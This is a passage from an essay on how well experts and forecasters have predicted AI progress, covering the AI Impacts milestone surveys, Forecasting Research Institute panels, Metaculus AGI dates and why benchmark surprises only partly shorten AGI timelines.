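Before 2016, the board game Go was a standard example of something computers would not master soon. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, told Wired that beating the best players might take another ten years, though he disliked making predictions. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. Coulom knew the subject very well and was still far off, but this is only one forecast, which people remember because it was wrong.

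AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning researchers about 32 specific milestones in 2016 and again in 2022, and Alexander graded the answers in June 2023. The 2016 group did well. Its median dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six, and it correctly predicted that AI would write a good high-school history essay in 2023.

The 2022 group did much worse. By the time Alexander wrote, AI had reached nine of the milestones, all earlier than the group's median dates. Three had happened before the survey began. One of these was beating top poker players, which AI did in 2019 but the median respondent expected in 2027. ChatGPT reached five more about three months after the survey, which respondents had expected to take between four and ten years.

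Alexander suspects that respondents choose a wait that sounds right for a problem's difficulty, whatever the year. If so, someone who answered "six years" in 2016 for a milestone that AI reached around 2022 would have been accurate, but would have given the same answer in 2022 and been wrong. Over those six years the median predicted date for the milestones moved three years later, halfway between keeping the same date and keeping the same wait. Respondents were also poor at judging which tasks were easier. The correlation between the order they expected and the order in which AI succeeded was only 0.1 to 0.2. In both surveys they expected the video game Angry Birds to be among the first tasks AI mastered, but in 2023 AI still hadn't beaten the best players.

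But the results for the 2022 group exaggerate its pessimism. Its earliest median date was 2024, so by June 2023 milestones could have come early but not late, just as only short predictions could be on Armstrong and Sotala's list of failures. Even a perfectly balanced group would have looked too cautious at that point. This bias is unlikely to explain the whole miss, though. Eight of the nine milestones came before the date by which respondents had given them a 10% chance, while a well-calibrated group would have had about three at most that early among all 32. But ChatGPT accounts for five of the nine, so these were not nine separate surprises.

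Questions with a fixed deadline avoid this problem, since forecasters can be wrong in either direction. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and superforecasters. Its report *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, on AI, climate and other subjects. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and much more accurate than educated members of the public, but both underestimated progress in AI.

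Newer panels have made the same mistake. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* (2026), the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute concluded from later results that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

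In a more dramatic case, the institute asked experts in 2025 about the Millennium Prize Problems. The median expert in Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040. Spread evenly over about 15 years, that is 4 percentage points a year, which implies perhaps a 5% chance of a solution as early as the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The experts may have put even less probability on the early years.

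Not every recent forecast has been too low. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in its 2025 survey were about right on benchmarks, underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue, and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. The participants chose to take a survey about AI progress and probably followed it closely, which may explain their accuracy on benchmarks.

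### From benchmarks to human-level AI

Forecasters who underestimate progress on benchmarks have good reason to move their dates for human-level AI earlier if those dates depend on the quantity they got wrong. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that superforecasters in 2022 gave only a 25% chance of AGI by 2048, and that their forecasts of how fast training runs would grow had already proved wrong. Anyone who reached a late date by assuming slow growth in computing power should revise it when that assumption fails.

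Benchmark surprises in general are weaker evidence that experts underestimate AI progress. Yudkowsky pointed out that the first impressive tasks AI manages will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated. Chess was one such task, and Deep Blue's win taught researchers more about chess than about general intelligence. Suppose experts think ten tasks are each ten years away, and they are right on average, but some tasks need five years and others fifteen. After six years, every completed task will have come sooner than expected, although the experts had no overall bias. Human-level AI also requires the harder tasks, which will take longest.

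Even a real bias about benchmarks might affect only part of the wait. A forecaster in 2022 might have expected AI to take 12 years to master tests of reasoning and programming, and another 18 to learn on the job, work reliably for months and deal with the physical world. That gives 2052. If the tests take half as long as expected and the rest doesn't change, the new date is:

2022 + 6 + 18 = 2046

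The first part went twice as fast, but the total wait fell by only a fifth. If the same methods also speed up the second part, perhaps because AI helps with the research, the total wait will fall by much more. Much of the disagreement about timelines is about this second part, which existing benchmarks don't measure well.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel seems to assume a long gap between AI that can do a day's software work and AGI. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave even odds that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median date for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. Some gap is reasonable, because the definition of AGI requires AI to outperform highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, but the experts would have to explain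 why it should last twenty years.

Forecasters revise their long-range dates after benchmark surprises, but not consistently. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the predicted date for one version of general AI was first 2055, fell to 2033 after GPT-3, and then rose by about 15 years for no clear reason. It fell sharply again in April 2022, when Google published its language model PaLM. Alexander found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 hardly affected it, whereas the researchers surveyed by Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues made their largest revision in the period when those two systems appeared. The Metaculus forecasters had apparently already learned from technical papers what the surveyed researchers learned when the products came out.
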